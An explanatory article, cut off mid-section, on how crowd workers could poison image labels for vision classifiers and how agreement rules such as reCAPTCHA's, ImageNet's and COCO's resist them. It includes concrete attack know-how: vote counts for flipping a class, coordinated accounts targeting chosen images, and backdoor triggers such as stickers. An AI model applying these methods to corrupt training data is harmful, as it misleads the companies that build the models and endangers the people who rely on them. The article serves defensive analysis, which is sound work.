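# Poisoning crowdsourced image labels: how false labels reach vision models, what they do, and how they are stopped

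## How a crowd's answers become the labels a vision model learns from

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from. An attacker can do this without breaking into a computer, because many vision models, the programs that name what a photograph shows, learn from images that a crowd has sorted into classes. The crowd may be paid workers, volunteers, or people who had to click on pictures to enter a website. Anyone who can join the crowd can answer falsely, and a false answer that gets past the checks becomes part of the training data. Below, a label is the class name attached to a training image, a worker is anyone who supplies labels, paid or not, and a requester is the organisation that wants them.

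### What a classifier learns from

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For one street photograph it might return 0.90 for fire hydrant, 0.06 for bollard and small amounts for the other classes, all adding up to 1. The class with the highest probability is its answer. The classifier calculates these probabilities from the pixels using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes supervised learning as training in which an algorithm receives labelled examples and adjusts the model to minimise a loss, a score for how badly the outputs fit the labels.

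The usual loss for a single image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. For the photograph above, the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, if it is labelled "fire hydrant", and −ln 0.06, or about 2.81, if it is labelled "bollard". The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The pull towards the labelled class is proportional to 1 − *p*, which is 0.10 for the correct label and 0.94 for the false one. Because the model already classifies this photograph correctly, the false label pulls about nine times as hard as the true label would.

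The label is the only part of the training calculation that represents what is really in the picture. Anything else the model has learned about what a hydrant looks like comes from other labels, so only correct labels on similar images counteract a false one during training.

### From photograph to trained model

A hypothetical company wants a classifier for objects in the street. It has 50,000 cropped street images in ten classes, including fire hydrants, bollards and litter bins, and 1,000 of the images show hydrants. Five workers label each image, which gives 250,000 answers, 5,000 of them for the hydrant images.

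First the company collects the images. Workers have no influence at this stage, but the person collecting the images may already be labelling them. The builders of ImageNet, a public collection of about 14 million images that was the field's standard training material for years, found their pictures by typing class names into image search engines. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, the collection's most used subset, and reports that the search query typically decided an image's single label, even when another object dominated the picture.

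Next the platform shows each crop to workers, who choose one of the ten class names. This is the step where a worker can lie. The person who writes the instructions also influences the labels, and a vague definition of "bollard" can unintentionally change hundreds of them. Software then combines the five answers about each image into one label, which is called aggregation. The simplest method takes the majority answer. ImageNet, the COCO collection and the reCAPTCHA puzzles each had their own acceptance rule. A worker cannot change the software, but enough workers giving the same answer will determine its output. An employee who can change the rule could alter far more labels.

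The company stores the result as a file that pairs each image with a class name. If it has thrown away the individual answers, nobody can later see how close any vote was. An employee or an intruder with write access could edit the file directly. Training code then reads the file and fits the model, so whoever controls the code could swap labels as the file loads. NIST lists this capability separately as source code control.

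Finally, the company tests the model on images it held back from training and counts how often the answers match the labels. The model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images it gets right. If the same crowd labelled the test images, a dishonest worker can corrupt those labels too, and a model that has learned the crowd's mistakes will be marked correct for repeating them. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original ImageNet-1k validation labels were incorrect. Under their new labels, the measured accuracy of supervised models rose by up to 1.2%, although part of such a rise may come from more lenient scoring, which accepts any of several right answers when an image contains several objects.

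### Three kinds of crowd

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was the best-known paid crowd for two decades and supplied ImageNet with about 49,000 workers from 167 countries. Kauffman, who relied on it as a full-time job, describes it in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) as a marketplace where requesters posted surveys, content moderation and AI training tasks for approved workers to complete. A task paid a few cents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), which also cites an undated Amazon figure of more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries.

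Becoming a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk was easy. Under its *Participation Agreement*, people who registered thereby declared that they were at least 18 and had the authority to accept the terms. They could then choose from the tasks on offer and keep working until a batch ran out. Requesters could protect themselves somewhat by restricting a job to a pool that Amazon called Master Workers, and they had 30 days to decide whether to approve and pay for each piece of work. Rejection was a real loss to someone working for the money, but it would have cost an attacker only a few cents.

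Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). From the same day, customers of SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's labelling service, could no longer send jobs to Mechanical Turk workers. The Next Web reports that the work has moved to newer firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, which sell curated workforces and expert annotation. A stranger would presumably find it harder to join a curated workforce, and much harder to join under many different names.

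Google's Crowdsource app, released in 2016, relies on unpaid volunteers. A user chooses a topic, such as cars, and is shown pictures and asked whether each one contains a car. They can answer yes, no or skip, for as many pictures as they like. Because users choose the topic, an attacker can go straight to the class they want to mislabel. Google validates answers by showing them to other users, and the app tells each user how many of their answers agreed with the community's. This encourages honest volunteers, but it would also give a dishonest one information about which of their false answers matched other users' answers.

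The third crowd consists of visitors to websites that use image puzzles, such as Google's reCAPTCHA, and most of them do not think of themselves as part of a crowd. The puzzle asks them to show that they are human by marking the squares that contain, say, a traffic light. They need no account with the puzzle's operator and get no pay. They cannot choose the pictures, but they can ask for a new puzzle or come back another day. A false click may keep a visitor out of the site if the operator already knows the answer for that picture. Whether such clicks are used to train driverless cars is a separate question.

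### How much of the labelling people still do

The company's arrangement, in which people answer every question about every image, is becoming old-fashioned. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a common pattern in recent work, in which a model proposes labels, a verifier scores them, and people redo a subset chosen by score. The size of that subset varies greatly between projects.

Some projects still have people review every item. For *NightIQA* (2026), a dataset for judging the quality of night-time photographs, four large models answered first, and the builders kept an answer only if at least three of them agreed. Annotators then reviewed each image, and a random 10% went through a second audit. In the annotation tool described in *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026), a person also reviews the model's proposals, and a verifier model sends doubtful items back for a second human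 review. The tool retrains both models on the accumulated data after each round, so an error that a reviewer misses or introduces influences the next round's proposals.

*iWorld-Bench* (2026) relies more on models. Each of its 330,000 video clips received three model verdicts, and people inspected only the 61,380 clips where the verdicts differed, plus 10,000 spot checks, or 21.6% of the total. No change was needed for 98.8% of the annotations. At the same rate, people would inspect 10,800 of the company's 50,000 crops, and those would seldom include a plainly visible hydrant.

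The largest of these projects, Meta's *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), trained a model that outlines every object matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". People did all the checking for the first 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team then trained AI verifiers on those people's accept-or-reject decisions, which roughly doubled the speed of the work. The next phase added 122 million pairs, with people concentrating on the hard cases. A further synthetic set of 1.4 billion object outlines involved no human labelling.

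Each of these figures covers a single project, and together they do not give an industry-wide share. An attacker has fewer human answers to falsify, and a model has often labeled the easy images before any person sees them. But each remaining answer has more influence, because a person's correction overrides the model's label and because a verifier trained on early human decisions is then applied to millions of images. Comparing human and model answers also still reveals mistakes in both. Volkov and colleagues report that, on a set of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time and were right to reject it the other half.

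### Mistakes, carelessness and lies

The file records a wrong answer but not the reason for it. Honest workers make mistakes because a picture is blurred or the classes are hard to tell apart. Volkov and colleagues show a sidewinder that was labelled in ImageNet as a Saharan horned viper, a snake that looks nearly identical to a non-expert. They note that majority voting removes random errors but not systematic ones like this, since five people with the same gap in their knowledge will agree on the same wrong answer.

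Careless workers want to be paid without doing the work. Some click at random, so with the company's ten classes they are right about one time in ten, and their errors are spread across the other nine classes. Others use software to do the task. The Next Web cites a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to complete their tasks, though those tasks involved writing, not images.

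A poisoner chooses which images to mislabel and which false labels to give them. Suppose a worker labels all 50,000 crops, calling the 1,000 hydrants bollards and labeling everything else correctly. That worker is 98% accurate and looks better than an honest worker who errs on one image in twenty and scores 95%. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, point out that most methods for combining answers assume that all workers mean well and make only random, unavoidable errors, an assumption that a poisoner breaks. It is unclear how many poisoners exist. Fang and colleagues argue that the attack is practical because crowds are open to newcomers, but that is not evidence of how often it happens.

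### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model states what an attacker can do. The one used here is narrow: the attacker controls some of the 250,000 answers, through one account or many fake ones, but cannot add, remove or alter training images, change honest workers' answers, edit the stored labels or touch the training code. This excludes dishonest employees and intruders, who could do more damage with less effort but are already a concern of ordinary computer security.

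Fang and colleagues also assume that the attacker brings in malicious workers, which they consider more realistic than modifying the answers of normal ones. Their attacker always knows how the requester combines answers, and knows either all or only some of the honest answers. Their experiments use numerical ratings, so their description of the attacker can be applied to image classes more safely than their measurements of the damage.

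Much of the research on label flipping, the replacement of correct labels with wrong ones on untouched images, assumes that the attacker can change training labels directly. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), the attacker changes labels in the victim's finished training set and succeeds if the trained model then gives a chosen answer for one chosen test example. This attacker knows what family of models the victim uses, but not the training procedure, the loss or the weights. A crowd worker has less control over the labels, because under a simple majority of five, it takes three false answers to guarantee one false label.

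The attacker's main difficulty is then getting enough accounts. Under Fang and colleagues' definition, an attacker needs α*n*/(1 − α) malicious workers to make up a share α of a workforce with *n* honest workers. With 900 honest workers, a one-tenth share takes 100 accounts. If the company hands out its tasks evenly, those accounts supply 25,000 of the 250,000 answers. Only 500 of those 25,000 are about hydrants, or one for every two hydrant images.

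## What an attacker wants from a false label

An attacker who controls 500 of the 5,000 answers about hydrants might want to make the company's classifier too unreliable to sell, or to make it fail only on one hydrant outside a particular building. The aim determines which images the attacker mislabels, how many labels must change and how likely the company is to notice.

Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish two aims that malicious workers can have when they vote on labels. In an untargeted attack, they want the combined answer to be wrong for as many images as possible. In a targeted attack, they care only about a chosen set of images. Winning these votes may not be enough for an attacker who wants to change what a trained model does, because the model may still learn to recognise hydrants despite some false labels.

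The official vocabulary for attacks on the model itself comes from NIST. The current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts poisoning attacks by objective. An availability breakdown makes a system useless to the people who rely on it, while an integrity violation makes it give the answers the attacker wants. Label flipping can serve either objective, although most of the research the taxonomy covers on targeted attacks assumes the attacker can alter the images but not the labels.

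### Five aims, tried on the hydrants

The crudest aim is to lower accuracy across all ten classes. The attacker labels hydrants as litter bins, litter bins as bollards, and so on. This requires no knowledge of the model, but it takes many false answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that label flipping may require a large percentage of false examples to degrade a whole model. They class this as availability poisoning and say that standard performance measures usually reveal it, because accuracy falls so far. The company would probably find out before release, but it would still have to pay to track down the false answers or collect 250,000 new ones. The attacker may only want to cause that expense.

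An attacker who concentrates on one class has to lie about far fewer images. Suppose that one of the company's ten classes is "background", for crops that show none of the other nine objects. To make the model miss hydrants, the attacker labels them as background and answers honestly about the other 49,000 images. Hydrants are the source class, the one the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and background is the target class, the answer the attacker wants instead. To make the model report hydrants where there are none, the attacker labels bollards as hydrants, which makes bollards the source class and hydrants the target. Either way, the attacker needs to give enough answers about the source class to win the vote on many of its images. The company's classifier would still work well on everything else. Attacks on a whole class are integrity violations. The NIST index has no separate entry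 for them, and the closest category in the taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning.

Subpopulation poisoning makes a model give wrong answers for a group of inputs that share certain features, such as hydrants photographed at night. The attacker labels hydrants as background in dark pictures and labels the rest correctly. If 100 of 1,000 hydrant images are night scenes, the attack involves only those 100. Vassilev and colleagues report that such attacks need little knowledge of the model, and that the number of poisoned examples grows with the size of the group. However, they describe label flipping as the method for text and tables and an optimisation-based method for images, so it is less certain how well flipped labels alone would work on night hydrants. The company might hear complaints about hydrants missed after dark, but it would probably blame the lighting.

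The narrowest aim is to change the model's answer for one chosen image, such as a particular security camera's view of a hydrant outside a bank. NIST calls this targeted poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues consider it easy for anyone who controls the labels, because the attacker can insert several examples with the wanted label and the model learns the wrong answer. It is harder for a crowd worker, who cannot insert pictures. The company's collection must already contain images that closely resemble the chosen one, the platform must happen to give them to the attacker's accounts, and the attacker must win the votes on them. The company would see at most one odd mistake.

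A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a trigger, such as a yellow sticker, is present. If the collection already includes enough hydrants with stickers, and the attacker labels those as background and all other hydrants correctly, the model may learn that rule. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. On a street, controlling the inputs can be as simple as putting a sticker on a hydrant. An attack on night hydrants differs from a backdoor because the attacker cannot control when it is dark.

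*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoored models as behaving normally until the trigger appears, so the company would have no reason to suspect anything before then. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of images containing the trigger that the model labels as the attacker wants.

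### What overall accuracy would reveal

Suppose the company tests its classifier on 10,000 correctly labelled images. Of these, 400 show bollards and 200 show hydrants, 20 of them at night. Suppose also that a classifier trained on honest labels gets 95% of every group right. The table gives the overall accuracy if each attack succeeds completely and does no other damage.

| Attack | Test images affected | Overall accuracy | What would reveal the attack |
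|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.0% | |
| Lower accuracy everywhere | Up to 10,000 | Falls sharply | Overall accuracy |
| Hydrants become background | 200 | 93.1% | Share of hydrants recognised |
| Bollards become hydrants | 400 | 91.2% | Share of "hydrant" answers that are correct |
| Night hydrants become background | 20 | 94.8% | Share of night hydrants recognised |
| One chosen image | 0 or 1 | 95.0% | A test on that image |
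| Backdoor | 0, unless the trigger occurs by chance | 95.0% | A test on images with the trigger |

Even the fall to 93.1% is easy to miss, because the company has no labels from honest workers to compare with and so can't tell that they would have produced 95.0%. The attack on night hydrants lowers overall accuracy by 0.19 percentage points, which is less than the test's standard error of about 0.22 points for 10,000 images. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose both class attacks, unless the same workers had also falsified the test labels.

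### Missed hydrants and phantom hydrants

Checking a class properly takes two measurements. Recall is the share of real hydrants that the model recognises, and precision is the share of its "hydrant" answers that are correct. If the model misses every hydrant, recall falls from 95% to zero. If it instead labels all 400 test bollards as hydrants, it still recognises 190 of the 200 real ones, so recall stays at 95% and a company that measured only recall would not notice the change. But precision is 32%, because only 190 of the model's 590 "hydrant" answers are correct, leaving other errors aside.

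The false labels also differ in how easy they are to find. If 500 images of bollards are labeled "hydrant", anyone who looks through the 1,500 images with that label will see that a third are wrong. If 500 images of hydrants are labeled "background", a reviewer has to find them among what may be many thousands of background images.

The two errors also have different consequences once the model is in use. For example, in a city where parking beside a hydrant is illegal, a self-parking car whose classifier misses a hydrant may park in front of it and obstruct a fire crew. The car's records would not show the error, because the classifier never reported an object there. If the classifier instead labels a bollard as a hydrant, the car skips a legal space. This annoys the passenger, who can see the bollard and complain.

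A phantom is usually the less dangerous error for this car, but enough phantoms can make a system useless. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack in which researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" full of words from legitimate email, so the filter flagged more legitimate messages. They class this as an availability attack, because people stop using a filter that blocks their real mail. Drivers could likewise switch off a parking system that detects too many phantoms.

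The harm also depends on which classes the attacker makes the model confuse. A car that only has to avoid collisions can safely mistake a bollard for a hydrant, because it must avoid both. To make that car brake when nothing is there, the attacker would need false hydrant labels on pictures of empty road.

### Who has tried, and why

Nobody appears to have documented crowd workers damaging a vision model by deliberately mislabelling images. Vassilev and colleagues list real poisoning attacks on three other systems: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files. All three kept learning from what outsiders sent them, so attackers could poison them after release. The Gmail attackers wanted to get their other malicious emails past the filter. If a marketplace trained its image filter on crowdsourced labels, someone selling banned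 goods online would have a similar reason to mislabel pictures of them.

In one well-documented case, a competitor sabotaged a crowdsourced project, though the crowd was not labelling images. In 2011 the US defence research agency DARPA offered $50,000 to the first team that could reassemble five shredded documents from pictures of the pieces. Harris, in *How A Lone Hacker Shredded the Myth of Crowdsourcing*, describes how a team from the University of California San Diego let anyone join its online puzzle, which a rival contestant and a friend then sabotaged. They undid the crowd's work in about 1% of the moves it had taken to assemble. The rival claimed to have recruited many attackers from the message board 4chan, but a later analysis of the records found that the two of them had done almost all the damage.

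The attacker had mixed motives. He was competing for the same prize, and he wrote to the team that crowdsourcing was "basically cheating", but he told Harris that he had done it "for the lulz", meaning for fun. Sabotage, protest and pranks are therefore hard to separate even when the attacker explains himself. The case is also weak evidence of how long false labels would survive, because people can see scattered puzzle pieces immediately.

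An earlier DARPA contest, in 2009, was more like labelling. Teams had to locate large balloons across the United States, and the winning team received more than 200 reported sightings, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate. Some of the false reports came with convincingly doctored photographs. Manuel Cebrian, who took part in both contests, later analysed such competitions with the game theorist Victor Naroditskiy and concluded that everyone should be expected to attack. That result applies to short contests for a prize. Harris adds that systems in which people build up a reputation, which can include labelling platforms, are probably less vulnerable.

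There is a little evidence that people mislabel images as a prank. On iNaturalist, volunteers post photographs of wildlife and identify the species, and the site uses the labelled photographs to train a computer vision model. In the forum post *May need to "clean up" another project*, a user reported that students seemed to be accepting the software's suggestions when these were funny, such as "dog", "horse" or "eel" for a picture of a human. This is one person's impression, and it does not show that the joke labels reached the training data. iNaturalist forbids intentionally false identifications and the use of extra accounts to confirm one's own identifications. A much larger prank, the flood of false reCAPTCHA answers described in Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), failed.

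Some people say they answer image puzzles wrongly in protest. After a video claimed that the puzzles train driverless cars, one commenter quoted by LADbible promised to "purposely pick the wrong ones from now on". A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Bots Are Better than Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs* (2023) described getting them wrong "over and over" as a form of rebellion. Neither comment is evidence that a false click ever reached a model. Other protesters corrupt content instead of crowd labels. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists who alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a project that supplies website owners with faulty code for AI companies' web crawlers to collect.

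To extort a company, an attacker would need to cause damage that the company can verify but cannot locate. A backdoor would suit this, because the attacker could demonstrate it on one image and demand money to reveal the trigger. But the company could refuse and buy new labels. At three cents an answer, 250,000 answers cost $7,500, so the threat would work only if retraining or a delayed launch cost far more. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that anyone has tried such extortion.

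Workers who mean no harm but want to be paid for no effort can produce similar data. If "background" is the first button on the screen and a worker always clicks it, that worker labels every hydrant as background, just as an attacker would who wants the model to miss hydrants. Unlike the lazy worker, the attacker usually labels the other classes correctly.

The reward can be something other than money. iNaturalist's guide to fabricated observations says they are rare and that the most common source is probably students who have to submit observations for a grade. These students generally take photographs from elsewhere and make up where and when they saw the animal or plant. The species name may still be correct, in which case the fabrication would not harm a vision model.

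## Requiring agreement before a label is trusted

A requester rarely knows whether a worker is honest. The usual precaution is an agreement rule, under which the requester asks several workers the same question and accepts an answer only when enough of them give it. The company's majority of five is one example. reCAPTCHA, which launched in 2007, used one of the best-documented early agreement rules. It first asked visitors to type words from old books and newspapers, and later showed them street scenes.

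### How reCAPTCHA settled on a word

*reCAPTCHA* (2008), by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, described the system in *Science*. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word was not in an English dictionary, the system distorted the word's image and showed it to a website visitor with a control word that had a known answer, placing the two in random order. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system let them through and recorded their other answer as a vote on the unknown word.

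Each human answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote. The system accepted a reading once it had at least 2.5 votes, so two people were enough if they agreed with each other and with one of the programs, and 67.87% of words needed only two human answers. If people disagreed, the system showed the word to more of them. It discarded a word as unreadable if six people asked for a different one before it had accepted any reading. When the first three people gave the same reading and neither program had produced it, the word also became a new control word.

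The team tested the results on 50 scanned articles from the *New York Times*. The system got 99.1% of the words right, with 216 errors in 24,080 words, while one of the recognition programs alone got 83.5%. Two professionals who transcribed the same articles made 189 errors at first. These figures show that voting corrects honest typing mistakes, but they don't measure how well it resists deliberate false answers.

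Because control words came from visitors' answers, a group of liars could in principle create control words with false answers. Von Ahn and colleagues called this "infeasible" in a footnote. A word became a control word only after three people in a row gave the same answer for it, and each of them also had to type a different control word correctly. The system had more than 100,000 control words, so an attacker who guessed all three at random would succeed about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts.

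That calculation applies to a program that cannot read the control words, but human attackers can read them. Visitors passed the puzzle 96.1% of the time, so three human attackers would all pass about 89% of the time. It is harder for them to all be shown the same unknown word.

### The flood of 2009

Users of 4chan tested the rule in April 2009. They had been rigging *Time* magazine's online poll of influential people with automated votes until *Time* added reCAPTCHA. According to Music Machinery, they then planned to type the control word correctly and enter "penis" for the unknown word, thousands of times. They could often tell the two words apart by appearance. If reCAPTCHA accepted "penis" as the reading of enough unknown words, the group's voting programs could get past the puzzle by typing it.

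Luis von Ahn, who led the reCAPTCHA project, replied that the plan could not work. The system served more than 400 million puzzles a week, he wrote, so 200,000 false submissions were far too few to poison it. It sent each word to several random users, and the attackers would have needed at least 100 times as many submissions "to get any traction".

The arithmetic supports him. If all 200,000 false answers had arrived in one week, they would have been 0.05% of the total, and the chance that three particular answers to a word all came from attackers would have been about 1 in 8 billion. With 100 times as many false answers, the share would have been 5% and the chance 1 in 8,000. At the 4 million words a day that von Ahn and colleagues reported in 2008, a 1 in 8,000 chance would have produced about 500 false words a day, unless other defences caught them.

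The true number of false words was probably well below 200,000. Von Ahn gave the same figure for all the votes the group typed by hand after *Time* added the puzzle to its poll, and the group later told voters to save time by typing only the control word.

This account comes from the defenders themselves. Music Machinery changed some of its wording after von Ahn asked it to make clear that nobody had hacked reCAPTCHA. It cites no outside search of the digitised texts for the false word. Ben Maurer, the project's chief engineer, added that filters detected people who always typed offensive answers. A reader objected that flooding the system with an inoffensive word, "cabbage", would have worked equally well. Maurer answered that the check for offensive answers was only one of several filters, and that a false result was "essentially impossible" even without it.

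The company could not rely on the same protection because its labelling job is far smaller. The 200,000 answers that made up only 0.05% of reCAPTCHA's 400 million would make up 80% of the company's 250,000.

### How many hostile workers a vote can absorb

Suppose that a share *a* of the company's workers are hostile and the platform assigns workers to images at random. Suppose also that every hostile worker calls a hydrant "background" and every honest worker labels it correctly. A hydrant gets the false label when at least three of its five workers are hostile. The probability of this is

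10*a*³(1 − *a*)² + 5*a*⁴(1 − *a*) + *a*⁵.

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five of the five workers are hostile. There are ten ways to choose three hostile workers, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. At *a* = 10%, the terms are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.9%.

| Hostile share of workers | Chance that a hydrant gets the false label | Expected number out of 1,000 hydrants |
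|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 9 |
| 20% | 5.8% | 58 |
| 30% | 16.3% | 163 |
| 40% | 31.7% | 317 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 500 |
| 60% | 68.3% | 683 |

When 10% of the answers about hydrants are false, the vote leaves fewer than 1% of the labels false. This protection weakens quickly as the share of false answers grows, and once *a* passes one half, most hydrants get the false label.

Buying more answers per image helps only below that point. With seven workers instead of five, the chance of a false label falls from 0.9% to 0.3% at *a* = 10%, but rises from 68% to 71% at *a* = 60%. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) starts from a general form of this result. Gao and colleagues proved in 2016 that, under certain conditions on the workers' skills, the error of a majority vote falls exponentially as the number of workers grows.

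Some mistakes by honest workers help the attacker. Suppose that 10% of workers are hostile and call hydrants "bollard", and that each honest worker independently makes the same mistake 5% of the time. Each answer then has a 14.5% chance of being "bollard", and the false label has a 2.4% chance of winning. That chance would be 0.1% without the attackers and 0.9% without the honest mistakes. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong name a hydrant gets should therefore choose the one that honest workers already give it by mistake.

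### When attackers choose their images

All these probabilities assume that images are assigned to workers at random. When 10% of workers are hostile, they cast about 500 votes on hydrants but produce only about nine false labels, because most of those votes fall on images with only one or two hostile votes, where honest workers outvote them. If hostile workers could put exactly three votes on each image they attacked, the same 500 votes would mislabel 166 hydrants.

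A classifier begins to learn the false name when roughly half the class is mislabelled. To mislabel 510 hydrants, just over half, an attacker would need 1,530 votes, or 0.6% of the company's 250,000 answers. Three accounts could cast them all if each mislabelled the same 510 images. If images were assigned at random and there were 900 honest workers, the attacker would need about 900 hostile accounts to mislabel as many.

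The three accounts would still have to label each image before honest workers took three of its five places. This is easier if the company releases all 50,000 images at once and lets workers browse them. Letting workers choose only a topic, as Google's Crowdsource app does, helps the attackers less because they cannot pick individual images. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, three accomplices who each finished the same batch would all have labeled every image in it, even if the platform had shuffled the order.

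A requester can prevent this by choosing the images for each worker and limiting how many each one may label. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 565 students labelled vehicles in 26,646 pictures from traffic cameras in Bengaluru, with an average of 4.97 students per picture. The students competed in teams of up to four, so possible accomplices already knew each other, but the organisers decided which pictures each student saw.

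A skip button can undo some of this protection. If the company's 1,000 accounts share the work evenly, each one labels 250 images, of which about five show hydrants. A hostile account could skip everything else until it had labeled 250 hydrants, which would take about 12,500 images. The company could stop this by counting skipped images towards each account's limit, but it would then lose some answers from honest workers who skip pictures they cannot identify.

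### The price of a stricter rule

The company could require more than a simple majority. The next table compares five rules, again assuming random assignment, honest workers who are always right and hostile workers who all give the same false answer. An image gets no label if neither answer receives enough votes.

| Votes required | False label, 10% hostile | No label, 10% hostile | False label, 30% hostile | No label, 30% hostile |
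|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% | 3.1% | 44% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27% | 2.7% | 63% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.2% | 83% |

If the company requires all three workers to agree, only 0.1% of hydrants get a false label when 10% of workers are hostile. But one hostile worker is enough to prevent agreement, and 27% of hydrants have both hostile and honest workers. If the company discards disputed images, the attacker removes 270 of its 1,000 hydrants from the training set, leaving about 730.

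Removing images does less harm than renaming them, because the remaining hydrants still have the right label. But an attacker who can choose images needs far fewer false votes to remove them. Under a rule that requires all five workers to agree, renaming 510 hydrants takes 2,550 false votes, while removing them takes 510. One account that labelled every hydrant "background" could remove the entire class.

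A requester can reduce the damage by asking more people about disputed images, as reCAPTCHA did with disputed words. If the hostile workers object only to hydrants, the company has 270 extra images to settle. An employee could look through them in about an hour and would notice that nearly all of them showed hydrants. If the hostile workers object to everything, about 13,500 of the 50,000 images need further votes. This costs more, but it also exposes the hostile accounts, because they are always in dispute.

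Strict agreement rules reject many images even without an attack, because honest labelers disagree. *VERDICT* (2026) reports a test in which four programs read drawings of chemical structures. When at least two programs had to agree, the system accepted 81.7% of the images, and 88.8% of the accepted readings were correct. When at least three had to agree, it accepted 52.1%, and 98.5% were correct. Requiring all four to agree cut the accepted share to 22.4% without making the accepted readings any more accurate. The team chose these thresholds on the same images it used to test them, so the accuracy figures are somewhat inflated.

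Requiring agreement also skews which images remain. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a finding that people who manage labelling projects often treat all low agreement as error, although widespread disagreement probably means an item is ambiguous or impossible to label. In the company's collection, workers would disagree most about hydrants half buried in snow or photographed at night. A strict rule would remove many of those images, and the classifier would learn mainly from hydrants in daylight.

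### What ImageNet and COCO required

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) showed workers a set of pictures from a search engine with the definition of one class, and asked whether each picture contained that object. They accepted a picture only if it received "a convincing majority of the votes", and they varied the number of votes by class.

To decide how much agreement a label needed, the ImageNet team first collected at least ten votes on each picture in a random sample from the class. They used these votes to calculate how likely a label was to be correct after any given combination of yes and no votes. They then collected votes on each remaining picture until this probability reached a preset threshold. After two yes votes and no votes against, the label "cat" had a 0.97 probability of being correct, but "Burmese cat" had only 0.83. After one yes and one no, the probabilities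 were 0.46 and 0.49.

This rule saves money on easy classes but also makes them easier to attack. If the threshold were 0.95, two dishonest yes votes would put a false picture into the cat class. A class as recognisable as hydrants would probably also need only two. An attacker would have plenty of wrong pictures to approve, because only about 10% of image-search results were correct. Keeping a correct picture out would be harder than under a unanimity rule. With two yes votes and one no, the probability for a cat is 0.85, so the system would go on collecting votes until honest workers outweighed the no vote.

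The form of the question also affects what a dishonest worker can do. Workers who answer yes or no about hydrants can keep a hydrant out of the class, but they cannot label it a bollard. The company's workers choose from ten class names, so they can do both with a single click.

The COCO collection, which has a fire hydrant class, began with the loosest possible rule. To avoid overlooking anything, Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) first showed each image to eight workers and treated a class as present if any one of them marked it. If each worker has at least an even chance of marking an object, the probability that all eight miss it is at most 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Even if 10% of workers deliberately ignored hydrants, this limit would rise only to about 0.8%.

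The loose rule lets in many false marks, which later stages were meant to remove. If 10% of workers marked hydrants that did not exist, 57% of images would leave the first stage with a false hydrant. A single worker then outlined each marked object, or could report that the image contained no object of that class. Three more workers judged the outline. If any of them objected, two others also judged it, and it was kept only if at least four of the five approved. If workers are assigned at random and honest ones reject every false hydrant, about 7 images in 100,000 would still have one after these checks.

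A real hydrant had less protection at the outlining stage. As Lin and colleagues describe the process, the worker tracing the outline could report that there was no hydrant, and nobody else had to confirm this. If 10% of these workers were hostile, they could delete up to 10% of the hydrants. But this job was harder to get than most, because workers first had to pass a training task for each class, and only about one in three did. The team also discarded all the work of anyone who consistently drew poor outlines. An attacker who traced other objects carefully would have passed both checks.

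The ImageNet team also used successive checks when it later added boxes around objects. One worker drew a box, a second checked it and a third checked that no object had been missed. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that checking a box takes much less time than drawing one, so a chain of checks costs less than having several people draw the same box. But with one person at each step, a hostile worker can get a bad box approved if the one person checking it is hostile or careless.

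### Mistakes that honest workers share

Multiplying probabilities makes sense only if workers make their mistakes independently. Data in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) show how far real workers depart from independence. Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Each image went to three workers, and the correct labels were already known.

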